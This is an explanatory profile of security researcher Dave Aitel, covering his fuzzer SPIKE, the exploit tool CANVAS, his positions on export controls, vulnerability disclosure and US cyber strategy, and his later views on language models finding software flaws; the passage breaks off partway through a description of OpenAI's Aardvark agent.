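# Dave Aitel on AI-driven hacking and cyber policy

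## Dave Aitel's career, tools and writing

Dave Aitel (born 1976) is a computer security researcher who has worked for three decades in offensive security, the practice of breaking into computer systems. Aitel worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, then founded Immunity, a company that sold hacking tools and training, and joined the AI company OpenAI in 2024. Aitel has also written for years about policy, including whether governments should restrict exports of hacking software, what intelligence agencies should do with the software flaws they find, and how the United States should act in cyberspace. More recently, Aitel has written about how AI changes these issues and whether governments should regulate AI.

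A vulnerability is a flaw in software that can let someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or input that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. Aitel gave an example of both around 2007 in *'Dailydave'*, an article in the trade magazine Dark Reading. A client hires Immunity to test its defenses, and Immunity's staff find a flaw in some obscure printer software on the client's machines, write an exploit and use it to get into the network. The flaw is a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it or has not fixed it. Once the maker publishes a fix, the flaw becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still present on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

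### From the NSA to OpenAI

Aitel grew up around Washington, D.C., and started at the NSA at eighteen. The agency's scholarship program paid the tuition at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in return for summers at the agency. Aitel stayed for about three years after college and, according to Dark Reading, left because government pay was too low. Aitel has not said what the work was. An old speaker biography, T.E.N.'s *Aitel David*, gives the job title as "computer scientist", in quotation marks.

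Aitel then worked for a time at the security consultancy @stake, and in 2002 he founded Immunity, based in Miami Beach. Cyxtera, a data center company, agreed to buy Immunity in January 2018. Cyxtera (2018) announced on June 11 that the sale was complete and named Aitel Chief Security Technology Officer. A month later, in *Peach season*, Aitel (2018) told friends and colleagues that the news was late because the team had been busy playing with Cyxtera's software. His example was a program for lawyers that searches millions of documents in any language and learns what to look for from a user's yes-or-no answers, so his interest in machines that read text came well before ChatGPT. Aitel left Immunity at the end of 2020, and SC Media's *Dave Aitel* lists his next job as partner at Cordyceps Systems, leading a team doing machine learning and data science.

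The date of Aitel's move to OpenAI determines which of Aitel's 2024 opinions came from an employee of an AI company. Lawfare's author biography, *Dave Aitel*, gives only the year. The indexes of Aitel's mailing list, *Dailydave* (2024), for April to June and July to September have no subject line announcing a new job. On July 24, in *LLMs and refusals*, Aitel (2024) complained that sending large jobs to commercial AI services gets expensive, and described setting up a server at home or work to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This weakly suggests that Aitel was not yet at OpenAI. Aitel (2025) first plainly writes as part of the company in *OpenAI Security Research*, a post from March 28, 2025, which uses "we" for the organizers of a conference on AI and security.

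Aitel wrote anything from 2025 onwards as an OpenAI employee, but he may have written the 2024 posts before or after joining. The timing affects how to read the July post, in which he wrote that an uncensored open-weight model as capable as GPT-4 frightens some people "for reasons that are beyond me". If he was still an independent researcher, this would be a working user's complaint about models that refuse harmless tasks, but if he was already on OpenAI's payroll, it would be a favourable comment about its competitors.

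### SPIKE

Aitel became known for a fuzzer called SPIKE. Fuzzing means finding flaws by feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. A crash often marks a spot where the program mishandles its memory, and many exploits start from such a spot. Fuzzing is easy to apply to a program that opens a picture file but much harder to apply to one that talks over a network, and Aitel wrote SPIKE to address that difficulty. In *The Advantages of Block-Based Protocol Analysis for Security Testing*, Aitel (2003) announced version 2.8 on February 4, 2003, along with a paper on how it worked. The paper's header is dated 2002 (Aitel, 2002), evidently because he wrote the previous year by mistake.

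Testing a server with altered messages is difficult because network messages include their own length. Suppose a web form sends the eight characters "name=Ann" under a header that includes the line "Content-Length: 8". To see how the server handles a long name, a tester replaces "Ann" with five thousand A's. The text is now 5,005 characters long, but the header still reads 8. The server either reads the first eight characters and ignores the rest, or rejects the message, so the code that might have failed on a long name never runs. Most protocols are harder to test because they put messages inside other messages, each with its own length, and changing the size of the innermost one makes all the lengths wrong. Aitel concluded that sending purely random data to such a program mostly wastes time. But writing a custom program to recalculate every length for every protocol is also a lot of work.

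SPIKE let the tester write the message as one flat string of bytes with named blocks marked in it. In the paper's smallest example, the script reserves four bytes for a length and names the reservation. It then opens a block with the same name, adds four bytes of data (01 02 03 04), and closes the block. SPIKE counts the bytes inside only when the block closes, then writes the total, 4, into the reserved space. If the tester puts in 5,000 bytes instead, SPIKE writes 5,000 there, and nothing else in the script has to change. Blocks can sit inside one another or overlap, so a script for an outer layer can ignore how the inner layers work.

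The tester then marks some fields as variable. SPIKE goes through them one at a time, trying overlong strings and awkward numbers from a shared list that grew as researchers discovered new kinds of attack. It can also falsify the length fields, which is a good test once the rest of the message is valid.

To test SPIKE, Aitel used it to look for an N-day, in this case a Windows service flaw that Microsoft had already described in a security bulletin. On average, one test in 170 reached the code that processed the string, so trying all 580 strings on the list would take 98,600 tests, or about an hour and a half. That is quick, but it assumes that the list already included a string of the right form, and Aitel openly said he had taken such strings from the service's documentation. He also acknowledged in the paper that there is no good way to measure a fuzzer, except perhaps by how easy it is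 to use. The flaws that nobody was looking for are better evidence that SPIKE worked. It found two similar ones in the same service, and dozens of new vulnerabilities elsewhere in a little over a year of development.

Aitel released SPIKE as free software, and other people built on the idea. In 2007 *Fuzzing Frameworks*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference, called SPIKE a household name, "depending on how geeky your household is". Later fuzzers worked differently. AFL, the best known, mutates files at random and keeps the mutations that reach new parts of the program, so it requires much less knowledge of the file format. Aitel did not think the newer approach had replaced the older one. In *The difference between block-based fuzzing and AFL* (2016), he wrote that comparing the two kinds was "more like apples to dragons" and argued that a SPIKE-like tool is often easier to set up.

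### CANVAS, a textbook and a conference

SPIKE finds vulnerabilities, and Immunity's main product, CANVAS, was a tool for exploiting them. Its customers were penetration testers, whom network owners pay to attack their networks and report what they could reach. Writing a reliable exploit can take an expert weeks, and few testers have the time or expertise. CANVAS gave them an up-to-date collection of finished exploits and an interface for running them and controlling compromised machines. Core Impact was a similar commercial product, and Metasploit was a free alternative. Together, the three turned exploits from something specialists made by hand into packaged products with customer support.

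That shift had consequences for policy because companies ship commercial exploits to customers, some of them abroad, so an export regulator can try to license them. The exploits also work equally well for contracted testers and criminals. Immunity had other similar tools. FinSMEs, reporting the Cyxtera deal, described one called Innuendo as a way to model data theft from a network, so that a client could find out whether anyone would notice.

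Aitel wrote *The Shellcoder's Handbook* (2004) with Jack Koziol, David Litchfield and several others. Shellcode is the small piece of machine code that an exploit gets the target to run, named for the command shell it traditionally opened for the attacker. The book taught readers how programs lay out their memory, how particular programming mistakes let an outsider overwrite it, and how to find those mistakes. Beginners had mostly learned this from scattered online articles and other hackers, and the book put it in a form that universities could teach from and companies could give to new recruits. Publishing it also suggested a belief that defenders are better off when many people know how attacks work.

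Immunity's annual conference in Miami, Infiltrate, took only talks on attack, while most security conferences also include talks on defense and a good deal of selling. Dark Reading's *Dave Aitel & Alex McGeorge*, a speaker biography, calls it "pure offense".

Aitel returned from the first Offensive AI Conference, in San Diego, in October 2025. His post *Offensive AI Con* (Aitel, 2025) compares it with Infiltrate and with Defcon, the enormous hacker gathering in Las Vegas. He describes Defcon as a place to go for the atmosphere. He had taken his children that summer and found it reassuring to be among some fifty thousand hackers soldering badges and dancing. He saw Infiltrate and the new conference as places to work, where the organizers tell the DJ to turn the music down so that people can hold fifty small meetings, and the audience goes to the talks because they matter. The San Diego organizers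 made no recordings and admitted people by invitation only. Aitel thought both rules improved the event, because people listen harder to a talk they can't watch later and behave better at a party they were lucky to get into.

Aitel also acknowledged in the post that the invitation rule has a drawback: a growing number of closed conferences may shut out people who are underrepresented in the industry or not yet established in it. One of the two talks he singled out illustrates the concern, because one of its speakers, Ruikai Peng, was apparently sixteen. Peng and his co-speaker, Olivier Laflamme, had built a method for analyzing finished programs with large language models (LLMs), which are AI models that learn from text and code and can read, write and reason about both. They showed the method finding a zero-day in a popular consumer device.

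### Where Aitel writes

Aitel started the mailing list Dailydave in 2003, and its readers are people who find and exploit vulnerabilities for a living. The public archive's front page, *Daily Dave Mailing List*, describes it as a place for vulnerability research, exploit development and gossip, and adds that many posts advertise Immunity products. Subscribers sent 1,440 messages in 2005, and around 2007 the list had some 4,000 registered users. In 2024 they sent only 41 messages, and Aitel wrote about half of those in the third quarter. The list is now closer to a newsletter with occasional replies than a forum, so a claim that goes unanswered there has not necessarily persuaded anyone.

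The Dailydave posts are short, fast and full of jokes, and they use metaphors where a policy paper would define its terms. In *the endless stream*, posted on the last day of 2024, Aitel (2024) compared people who carry too many secrets to collapsing stars, wrote that "at the heart of our discipline there must remain a jester", and recommended two podcasts. *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge* (Aitel, 2024) moves from primitive hominids to deep learning in two sentences. The posts are fun to read but sometimes hard to interpret precisely, because Aitel often makes a strong claim in a metaphor and leaves out qualifications he might add if asked.

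On the blog CyberSecPolitics, Aitel writes at greater length for people who make or study policy, often in reply to a particular article or proposal. He writes as a practitioner who thinks the policy world has its technical facts wrong. He also writes essays for Lawfare, an American publication on national security law and policy read by lawyers, officials and academics. In these essays, which are edited and sometimes co-written, he explains each step of his argument. When the same opinion appears in more than one of these places, the Lawfare version is usually the one to treat as his considered position.

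### Commercial interests

Aitel made his living selling exploits for most of the years in which he argued about export controls and vulnerability disclosure. Immunity's customers were large companies and government agencies, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cyxtera to Acquire Immunity Inc*, and the company had also worked under contract for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A license requirement for hacking tools would have taken up its time and reduced its sales, as would a rule that anyone who finds a flaw must report it to the software's maker. Immunity told its paying clients about the zero-days it found but did not tell the makers. "Typically, informing a vendor is a giant waste of time," Aitel told Dark Reading. Immunity also bought zero-days from outside researchers, a practice that critics said encouraged a black market.

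None of this makes Aitel's arguments wrong. Someone who has shipped exploits to foreign customers knows things about a licensing rule that its drafters may not. But he had a stake in the outcome, and his opponents were entitled to point that out.

Aitel's commercial interest is different now. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* lists him among the contributors to an AI agent, which is an LLM with tools that can take many steps towards a goal on its own. The agent searches code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes, and OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. Aitel therefore gains if people believe that LLMs are good at finding flaws and that defenders should buy them. OpenAI says its practice is to report the flaws that the agent finds in open-source software to its maintainers. This is very different from Immunity's practice in 2007, but a company's policy is not evidence that Aitel's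 own opinion has changed.

Aitel still advertises on Dailydave. In January 2026 he ended *feeling the air*, a reflection on how security tools have changed, with a link to a job opening on the team. Two months later, in *OpenAI Codex Security*, Aitel (2026) urged subscribers to try the product and say publicly what they thought of it. He also challenged them to test it by building a realistic vulnerability that a human could spot.

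## Export controls, vulnerability disclosure and US cyber strategy

Aitel made much the same complaint in all three policy disputes. He said policymakers were trying to judge tools and flaws in isolation, without understanding how attackers combine them.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty states on which arms and dual-use goods to put under export control. Each member writes the shared list into its own law. In December 2013 the members added two entries on surveillance technology, one covering systems that monitor internet traffic and the other concerning "intrusion software". The Carnegie Endowment (2015) traces the decision to reports of surveillance sales to governments such as Bahrain's and Muammar Gaddafi's in Libya. Critics particularly blamed France and the United Kingdom for allowing such exports, and each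 country eventually proposed an addition to the list.

To meet that definition, software must be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that confines a program to one part of the computer. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. Most working exploits do this. A 2015 post on the blog Shostack + Friends, *Wassenaar Restrictions on Speech*, mocked the definition with attacks short enough to type from memory into a tweet, and invited someone to file the paperwork to export them on paper.

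The members listed the software that generates, operates, delivers or communicates with intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. This was supposed to leave researchers free to swap exploits while controlling sales by companies that make spyware systems. An exploit inside Immunity's CANVAS is intrusion software, so it needs no license. But CANVAS prepares that exploit and delivers it to a target, so the entry covers CANVAS just as it covers a spyware company's control panel. "Technology" includes know-how, so an engineer who emails a foreign colleague about getting past a Windows protection might need a license too.

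The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015. It would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that had zero-day capabilities.

Aitel's main objection was that export controls work for hardware, which an inspector can measure, but not for software. A rule can cover antennas above a certain power, but no similar measurement shows whether software "defeats a protective countermeasure". Regulators then have to consider what the software could be used for, and often end up relying on its marketing. He thought the entry on network surveillance had the same problem. It covers products that collect, index and search network data and map the relations between users. Banks buy products like that to find intruders on their own networks, and nothing in the entry separates a bank or a small university from a national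 internet provider. Aitel later made a similar objection to regulating AI that finds zero-days.

He also argued that licensing is expensive for small companies even when the government approves almost everything, and that foreign buyers can get similar tools from countries outside the arrangement. In a series of CyberSecPolitics posts ending with *A Permanent Revolution* (2017), he complained that officials had tried to ban penetration testing software "without so much as sending a Facebook message" to the American companies that sell it. He admitted elsewhere that "ban" was an exaggeration, and that he thought the controls would work more like a slow disease.

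Supporters of the controls mostly agreed that the wording was a problem. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy forum, that they had meant to curb trade in large commercial surveillance systems and leave researchers' exploits alone. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* describes the drafters' intentions similarly, but acknowledges that the control on technology was still a worry. The digital rights group EFF (2015) and its co-signers told the Commerce Department that a narrow rule could address spyware sales without harming research tools. So the main disagreement was over whether anyone could write such a rule. Aitel doubted it, but in his objections he did not explain what else would stop a company from selling spyware to a police state.

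Commerce backed away from its draft, and the Commerce Secretary announced that the United States had proposed eliminating the control on intrusion-software technology, according to remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016). In December 2017 the other members kept the entry but narrowed the software it covers and exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin (2019), in *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, expected new American rules soon, but Commerce did not publish them until October 2021.

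The 2021 rule lets American companies export these tools to most buyers without a license. It still requires one for most sales to governments on a list of countries that includes China, Russia, Libya and Bahrain, and adds restrictions on private buyers in some of them. Aitel was right that the 2015 draft covered legitimate products, and the government effectively conceded this. But the final version is close to what EFF had said was possible. It bases its restrictions on who the buyer is, so the vague definition of the software matters less.

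### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government procedure for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day it holds or keep it for use. "Equities" are the competing interests. For example, the NSA may want to use a flaw for spying, while another department wants the maker to fix it. *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Willcockson, 2021) traces the procedure from its origins to the charter the White House published in November 2017.

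Under the charter, an agency that finds or buys a zero-day submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The other agencies have five working days to agree or object. If they disagree, their experts discuss the flaw, and a board drawn from intelligence, military, law enforcement and civilian departments decides, by majority vote if necessary. When the board chooses disclosure, the agency tells the software's maker, normally within seven working days. When it chooses secrecy, it reviews the flaw a year later. Some flaws never reach the board because the government has promised a seller or a foreign partner to keep them secret.

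In *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, Aitel and Tait (2016) attacked the process before the charter was public. Matt Tait had worked for GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. They reduced the decision to whether the government will use a flaw and whether the flaw is too dangerous to keep. An agency should usually disclose a flaw it can't exploit, or one in software that Americans use heavily and their adversaries rarely use. In harder cases, they thought officials were guessing, and that judging hundreds of flaws a year properly would take an expert staff of thousands.

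In the 2017 posts, Aitel used the example of DirtyCow, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. He listed about ten questions about it, including whether it affects Android, how many years of old versions have it, and whether the exploit still works on a machine with very little memory or under heavy load. He estimated that each question would take an experienced team at least a day to answer. At that rate, a hundred flaws would need about a thousand days of work from people who could otherwise be writing exploits.

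The flaws also depend on one another, because a modern attack usually needs several in a chain. In *A 2020 Look at the Vulnerability Equities Process* (2020), Aitel wrote that the VEP's "original sin" was judging them one at a time. Suppose the NSA reports a weak flaw in the 3D graphics code of a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual computers on one machine. The maker and outside researchers start examining that code, and they may find a much better flaw nearby that the NSA was using. "A crappy VMWare escape is right next to a really good one", Aitel said on a 2016 panel, according to The CyberWire.

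Disclosing a flaw after using it can also expose past operations. Aitel and Tait assumed that a careful target records all its network traffic. When Microsoft publishes the details of a flaw, Russian analysts can search old recordings for signs of it, find out which machines the Americans broke into, and remove whatever the Americans left there. For this reason, Aitel and Tait rejected a popular compromise in which agencies use a flaw briefly and then report it. They also wrote that fully integrating a new flaw into operations takes about two years.

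They wanted the government to set broad goals, such as giving the Defense Department first claim on flaws in software common in Iran, or getting Microsoft to fix the flaws a Chinese team was finding in Word. But somebody would still have to work out which flaws each goal covered, so this would not avoid the detailed judgments they thought officials couldn't make.

Advocates of disclosure generally accepted that agencies need some secrets. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, proposed in a 2016 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that the government publish its criteria, regularly review the flaws it keeps secret and stop signing purchase agreements that prevent disclosure. Aitel replied that sellers would charge much more for full rights or sell to other buyers. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs*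 made a more basic objection to Aitel and Tait. It argued that the VEP exists to weigh other interests against those of intelligence agencies, so inconveniencing them doesn't show that it has failed.

Jason Healey's group at Columbia University tried to estimate how many flaws the NSA holds. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier 2017) gives the figure as 50 to 250. A stock of that size would be manageable to review each year, which helps Healey's case for a stronger VEP, but each disclosure would also remove a larger share of the NSA's stock than if it held more flaws.

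In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017), Trey Herr and the security writer Bruce Schneier made the case from the victims' side, citing WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks that year that damaged computers around the world. Both used an exploit that the NSA had developed and lost to a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Aitel and Tait had drawn the opposite lesson from the group's first leak, in August 2016, arguing that an agency that can lose its tools overnight needs plenty of spares. Spares would let the NSA continue its operations but would not help a hospital that the stolen exploit had shut down.

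### How often two people find the same flaw

Apart from theft, the risk of keeping a flaw secret depends on whether anyone else finds it. If Chinese or Russian teams rarely do, the NSA can keep it at little risk to Americans. In *Clickbait policy-making* (2016), Aitel wrote that a pro-disclosure paper from New America's Open Technology Institute had to include the exact percentage of the "stockpile" that adversaries use. Schneier recommended the same paper a week later in *More on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (2016). Neither side had good numbers until 2017, when two studies appeared.

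In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart examined 207 vulnerabilities, spanning 14 years, from a private group that develops exploits. About 40% were still unknown to the public. People outside the group found and published an average of 5.76% of the vulnerabilities over a year, and less than 1% over 90 days. Flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

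Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, worked from the records that software makers keep of reported flaws. They took mostly high and critical flaws and counted one as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it before the fix became public. The revised results were:

| Software | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser), 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
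| Android (phone system), 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser), 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library), 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Herr told CyberScoop that if the rate was this high, the government should keep fewer flaws or examine its choices more aggressively.

Aitel went through the data for the first version, from July 2017, and found a serious mistake. That version listed 468 duplicates among 3,397 Chrome records, but most were repeat reports of the same flaw filed by Google's automatic fuzzing system. Herr and Schneier admitted the error within a week. They also withdrew an attempt to apply their rates to the NSA's stock of vulnerabilities, because nobody outside the agency knows what is in it. They then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and arrived at the 10.8% in the table.

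Aitel's own corrected rate was much lower, at 1.3%. He treated duplicates as genuine only if they had a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and counted about 45. His rate is almost certainly too low, because he removed duplicates without a CVE number but still divided by all 3,397 records. Herr and colleagues describe a Chrome flaw that his filter would miss, which two people reported ten days apart in December 2010 and which never got a CVE number.

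The remaining gap with RAND comes largely from the kinds of flaws in the two collections. People who report browser flaws are often after a reward, and many run similar fuzzers on the same code, so they find the same flaws. RAND's flaws came from specialists who wanted them for attacks. Figures that Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs, gave to Herr and colleagues also suggest that the most severe flaws collide less often, at 16.9%, against more than 25% for the next two levels. RAND also measured how often a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any two people who reported the same one.

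RAND's rate is probably the better guide to what the NSA keeps, but it comes from a small, private collection, so outsiders can't check it as Aitel checked the Chrome data. If the rate stays at 5.76% a year, other people will publish about a quarter of the flaws that an agency keeps for five years.

Both studies also leave out the case that matters most to this argument, in which a Chinese team finds a flaw the NSA already knows about and keeps it secret. Aitel wrote in 2017 that a real measurement of this would be top secret. If so, he had asked his opponents for a number they could not get, and his and Tait's own claim that disclosure rests on a "false premise" about overlap is just as untested. The studies' figures may also become outdated, since better automated tools change how likely a rival is to find the same flaw, as Aitel acknowledged in a 2020 post.

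### Cyber Command and international norms

Aitel did not object to the United States hacking its rivals. In the same 2020 post he wanted blanket approval for fast-moving missions, so that operators could use an exploit first and go through the VEP afterwards. However, he doubted the value of some operations.

Cyber Command, the part of the US military that operates in computer networks, had adopted a policy of "defending forward", which means confronting hackers in foreign networks before they reach American ones. In *Defending Forward, aka, hacking the hackers* (2020), Aitel argued that this is expensive and that its effects don't last. When the United States exposes a group's tools, the group switches to its backups or spends a few months writing new ones, which are usually better and harder to track. The group may also work out how the Americans found it, and then find the Americans' own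 malware. He thought indictments could backfire too, because a Chinese hacker who can't travel or take a job in private industry has more reason to stay with the government.

General Paul Nakasone, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA, had compared the policy to naval patrols. *Gen. Nakasone on US Cyber Command* (2019) quotes his argument that naval forces "do not defend by staying in port". The comparison explains why Cyber Command operates abroad but doesn't answer the point about rebuilding. A better answer is that a group rewriting its tools has less time for attacks, so repeated disruption could be worthwhile even if each operation achieves little. That depends on how much access the United States gives up each time, which the public record doesn't show. War on the Rocks raised a separate concern about whether American teams would work inside allies' networks without permission.

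Aitel's views on rules for these operations are harder to reconcile. In 2017, he argued that outsiders could not call NotPetya an indiscriminate weapon, because they didn't know what its makers knew about the likely damage. The White House disagreed in February 2018, calling the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" after it had caused billions of dollars in damage far beyond Ukraine. *Responsible Cyber Offense*, a 2021 Lawfare essay that Aitel wrote with Perkovich, Adams and others, argued that major powers must make their offensive operations more predictable to reduce the risk to everyone. If Aitel was right in 2017, it would be very difficult to tell whether a state was following the rules he supported in 2021.

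He was also skeptical of the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, who worked on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. They argued that a state's sovereignty extends to computers on its territory. Aitel replied that states have no territory in cyberspace. He gave the example of the FBI, which hacks computers hidden by the anonymity network Tor without knowing which country they are in. His example shows that the rule is hard to follow, but the computers are still in some country, and its government may well object.

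In April 2020 Aitel added that any agreement would have to include many more countries than the three biggest, since South Korea, Japan and the Scandinavian states were already very capable. He thought this made the talks unrealistic. A United Nations group open to all member states did agree on a report in March 2021, although the norms it endorsed were voluntary.

In 2017, Aitel suggested that the United States limit how many times a year it intercepts a company's products in transit to install backdoors, and perhaps publish the number. He argued that a company can improve its code to reduce vulnerabilities but can't do much about its own government tampering with its shipments. He didn't explain how other countries would check the number.

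### Turning off risky browser features

Aitel objected to fixing flaws one at a time. In a June 2024 post to Dailydave, he therefore urged the government and large organizations to turn off browser features that keep producing new vulnerabilities, starting with just-in-time (JIT) compilation.

Web pages contain programs written in JavaScript. A browser can run them one instruction at a time, which is slow, or use a JIT compiler to translate the parts that run most often into fast machine code while the page is open. To speed up that code further, the compiler works out which values are possible and removes safety checks that seem unnecessary. Removing a check that was needed can give an attacker control of the browser.

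Aitel's example was negative zero. JavaScript has both 0 and −0, which are equal in most comparisons but not all. Suppose a malicious page tests whether a result is −0, counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, multiplies that by 1,000, and uses the answer as a position in a list of ten items. If the compiler wrongly rules out −0, it treats the position as always 0 and removes the check that the position is inside the list. When the result is −0, the position is 1,000, and the program reads memory far beyond the end of the list. An attacker can often build on this to read and change other memory and eventually run code.

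Google has added another sandbox to confine attackers who exploit such a mistake. Aitel thought attackers would get through this one too, as they had through earlier ones. He pointed out that Microsoft Edge already has a strict security mode that turns off JIT compilation, and said users wouldn't notice the difference. He also wanted most websites to lose access to features they don't need, such as location and video, and blamed targeted advertising for how much browsers offer by default.

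Microsoft's figures support much of this. When its browser security team announced the experiment in 2021, it said JIT compilation accounted for about 45% of recent vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine that Edge shares with Chrome. The team found that users rarely noticed the change in daily browsing, although one benchmark score fell by as much as 58%. An office that mainly uses email and simple web forms could probably accept the slowdown, but people who run demanding programs in the browser would need exceptions.

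## Whether language models can find software vulnerabilities

By late 2024, Aitel thought LLMs could already find real vulnerabilities if people set them up carefully. He was right, but he underestimated how soon they would also exploit what they found.

### Lessons from Vulnhuntr

In November 2024, Aitel wrote to Dailydave about a talk he had enjoyed at NO HAT, a security conference. The speakers, Marcello Salvati and Dan McInerney, had built Vulnhuntr, a program that uses an LLM to look for vulnerabilities in Python applications. Aitel summarized six of their lessons and mixed in his own comments.

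Salvati and McInerney found that LLMs are unreliable when the task is broad, so they gave the model very specific instructions and made it answer in a fixed format. Aitel added that "the naive metrics people are providing are probably not useful". He presumably meant that a low score may come from a vague question rather than a weak model.

Vulnhuntr also followed the code from the user's input to the output and gave the model only the relevant pieces. Suppose a website lets users download a report by name. One function takes the name from the web address, another adds it to the path of the reports folder, and a third opens the file. If none of them rejects a name like "../../passwords", a user can read files outside the folder. Each function looks harmless by itself, so the model needs to see all of them together. Aitel thought Vulnhuntr selected code very well, and that doing so would matter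 even for a model like Google's Gemini, which could take in much more text at once.

Salvati and McInerney warned against relying on two popular techniques. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of vulnerable code, can make it raise many false alarms. Retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for text related to the question and adds it to the prompt, may not be precise enough to pick out the right functions. Aitel was glad to learn that others were having these problems, because most people assumed that these techniques were the way to build a tool for finding vulnerabilities.

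Aitel disagreed somewhat with their claim that the wording of prompts makes a huge difference. In his experience, it matters less as models get larger. They also reported that LLMs were good at getting around security checks and following flaws that take several steps. Aitel thought researchers still had a lot of work to do to learn how models do this and what their limits are.

### Do LLMs need to reason?

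In *(the root of the root and the bud of the bud)*, Aitel (2025) compared LLMs to fuzzing, which many experts considered stupid when he started writing fuzzers. He argued that both are ways of reasoning about code. A fuzzer's results are easy to check because the program either crashes or doesn't. But a fuzzer doesn't explain the flaws it finds, and it often can't reach the important ones. Aitel thought LLMs could help with these limitations. He predicted that in "a couple years at most" any organization that didn't use them widely for security would be behind.

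Thomas Dullien, another vulnerability researcher, didn't think it mattered whether LLMs reason. Dullien (2025) wrote that someone who lights a fire by smashing stones together doesn't need to show that the stones reason. He had rejected fuzzing for too long because he valued hard abstract thinking for its own sake, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake.

Sean Heelan (2025) suggested, more practically, treating an LLM like a fuzzer rather than a single artificial brain. Most of its many answers can be nonsense as long as something else reliably picks out the good ones. If one answer in a million is right and a computer can check them all, ten million answers should yield about ten flaws. Much of the later progress came from this kind of automatic checking. Darren Bounds (2025) went further than Aitel and expected traditional human-led vulnerability research to be short-lived, with very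 rapid change over the next 24 months.

Testing these systems was still difficult. In March, Aitel (2025) complained in *Cyber Reasoning Systems* that the available test data was "sparse or incomplete". Programmers save changes to code in steps called commits, and Aitel wanted to know which commit introduced each flaw and which fixed it. The data usually gave only a commit where the flaw might have existed. If a model reports the flaw in an earlier version, the tester can't tell whether the model or the data is wrong.

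### The Lawfare essay on hazards and risks

Aitel developed the point about testing in June 2025 with Dan Geer, a veteran security researcher and senior fellow at In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) called finding zero-days in mature, widely used software "the one true unsaturated evaluation left for LLMs". A test is saturated when the best models score so well that it no longer separates them. Their claim was an exaggeration, since models still did badly on plenty of other tests in mid-2025. Zero-days are useful as a test because a model can't have memorized a flaw that nobody has published. However, nobody knows how many flaws the software contains, so nobody can calculate what share the model missed.

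Aitel and Geer criticized tests and tools that only label each piece of code "vulnerable" or "safe". They distinguished a hazard, which is a flaw in the code, from a risk, which is a flaw that an attacker can reliably use. Suppose two companies run the same web server, and one function in it mishandles long messages. Anyone on the internet can send long messages to the first company's server, but a filter at the second company rejects them before they reach the server. The function is a hazard at both companies but a risk only at the first, and labeling the function can't show that difference.

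They called a tool that only matches patterns a "pointing machine", like a child who can point at a dog and name it without knowing whether it bites. They wanted a "knowing machine", which would understand how code behaves in its surroundings and whether a flaw is dangerous there.

Some vulnerabilities have no faulty line of code. Their example was Spectre, which researchers revealed in 2018. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside a list before reading the item there. To save time, the processor guesses that the check will pass and reads ahead. If an attacker supplies a position outside the list, the processor may briefly read a secret value, say 75, and use it to fetch slot 75 of another table. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but slot 75 stays in its fast memory. The attacker times a read of each slot, finds that 75 is the quickest, and learns the secret.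 The program did include the right check, so a test that requires naming the faulty line has no good answer.

Aitel and Geer suggested asking the model instead for an input that defeats the program. This would be a better test because someone can run the input and see what happens, as with a fuzzer.

AI companies use cyber tests partly to decide how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves its highest cyber risk level for models that can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help. This is close to the test that Aitel and Geer favored. Mozilla (2026) credited OpenAI's Preparedness group and the researcher Bill Demirkapi with finding a high-severity vulnerability in Firefox that May. Anthropic had historically used benchmarks to track these abilities, but it also tested Claude Mythos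 Preview on finding zero-days. It gave that model to a limited group of partners in April 2026.

A company that relied on labeled snippets instead could overrate a model that recognizes flaws but can't exploit them, or underrate one that labels code badly but can build a working attack. However, Aitel and Geer did not discuss the companies' risk frameworks in the essay, and Aitel did not directly criticize them in his Dailydave posts on AI bug finding.

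### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI announced Aardvark, the agent that Aitel helped build, in October 2025. OpenAI described four steps. Suppose a developer adds a page where customers can download invoices by number:

1. Aardvark has already read the whole repository, meaning the project's code and its history, and written a threat model, which describes what the software needs to protect. Here, it would include that customers must not see each other's invoices.
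2. It compares the new commit with the threat model and the rest of the code, and notices that the page never checks who owns an invoice.
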